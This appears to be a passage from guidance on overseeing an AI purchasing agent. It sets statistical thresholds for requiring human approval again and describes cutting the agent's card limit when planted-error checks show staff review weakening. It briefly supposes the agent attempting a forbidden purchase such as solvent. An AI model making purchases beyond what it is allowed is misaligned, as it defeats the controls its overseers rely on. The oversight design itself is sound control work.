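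For other triggers, the company needs to choose a number in advance. If 2% of orders are normally wrong, the company should expect about two wrong orders in every 110. Six or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so it is reasonable to require approval again at six while someone finds the cause. A single serious error, such as an attempt to buy solvent, should be enough to require approval again.

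Weaker review by staff can also be a reason to narrow the delegation. If staff catch only 5 of the next 20 planted errors, the agent's effective autonomy has risen, even if the agent is working as well as before. Asking the same tired people to approve every order probably won't help, so the company should put less money on the card until it finds a review that works.
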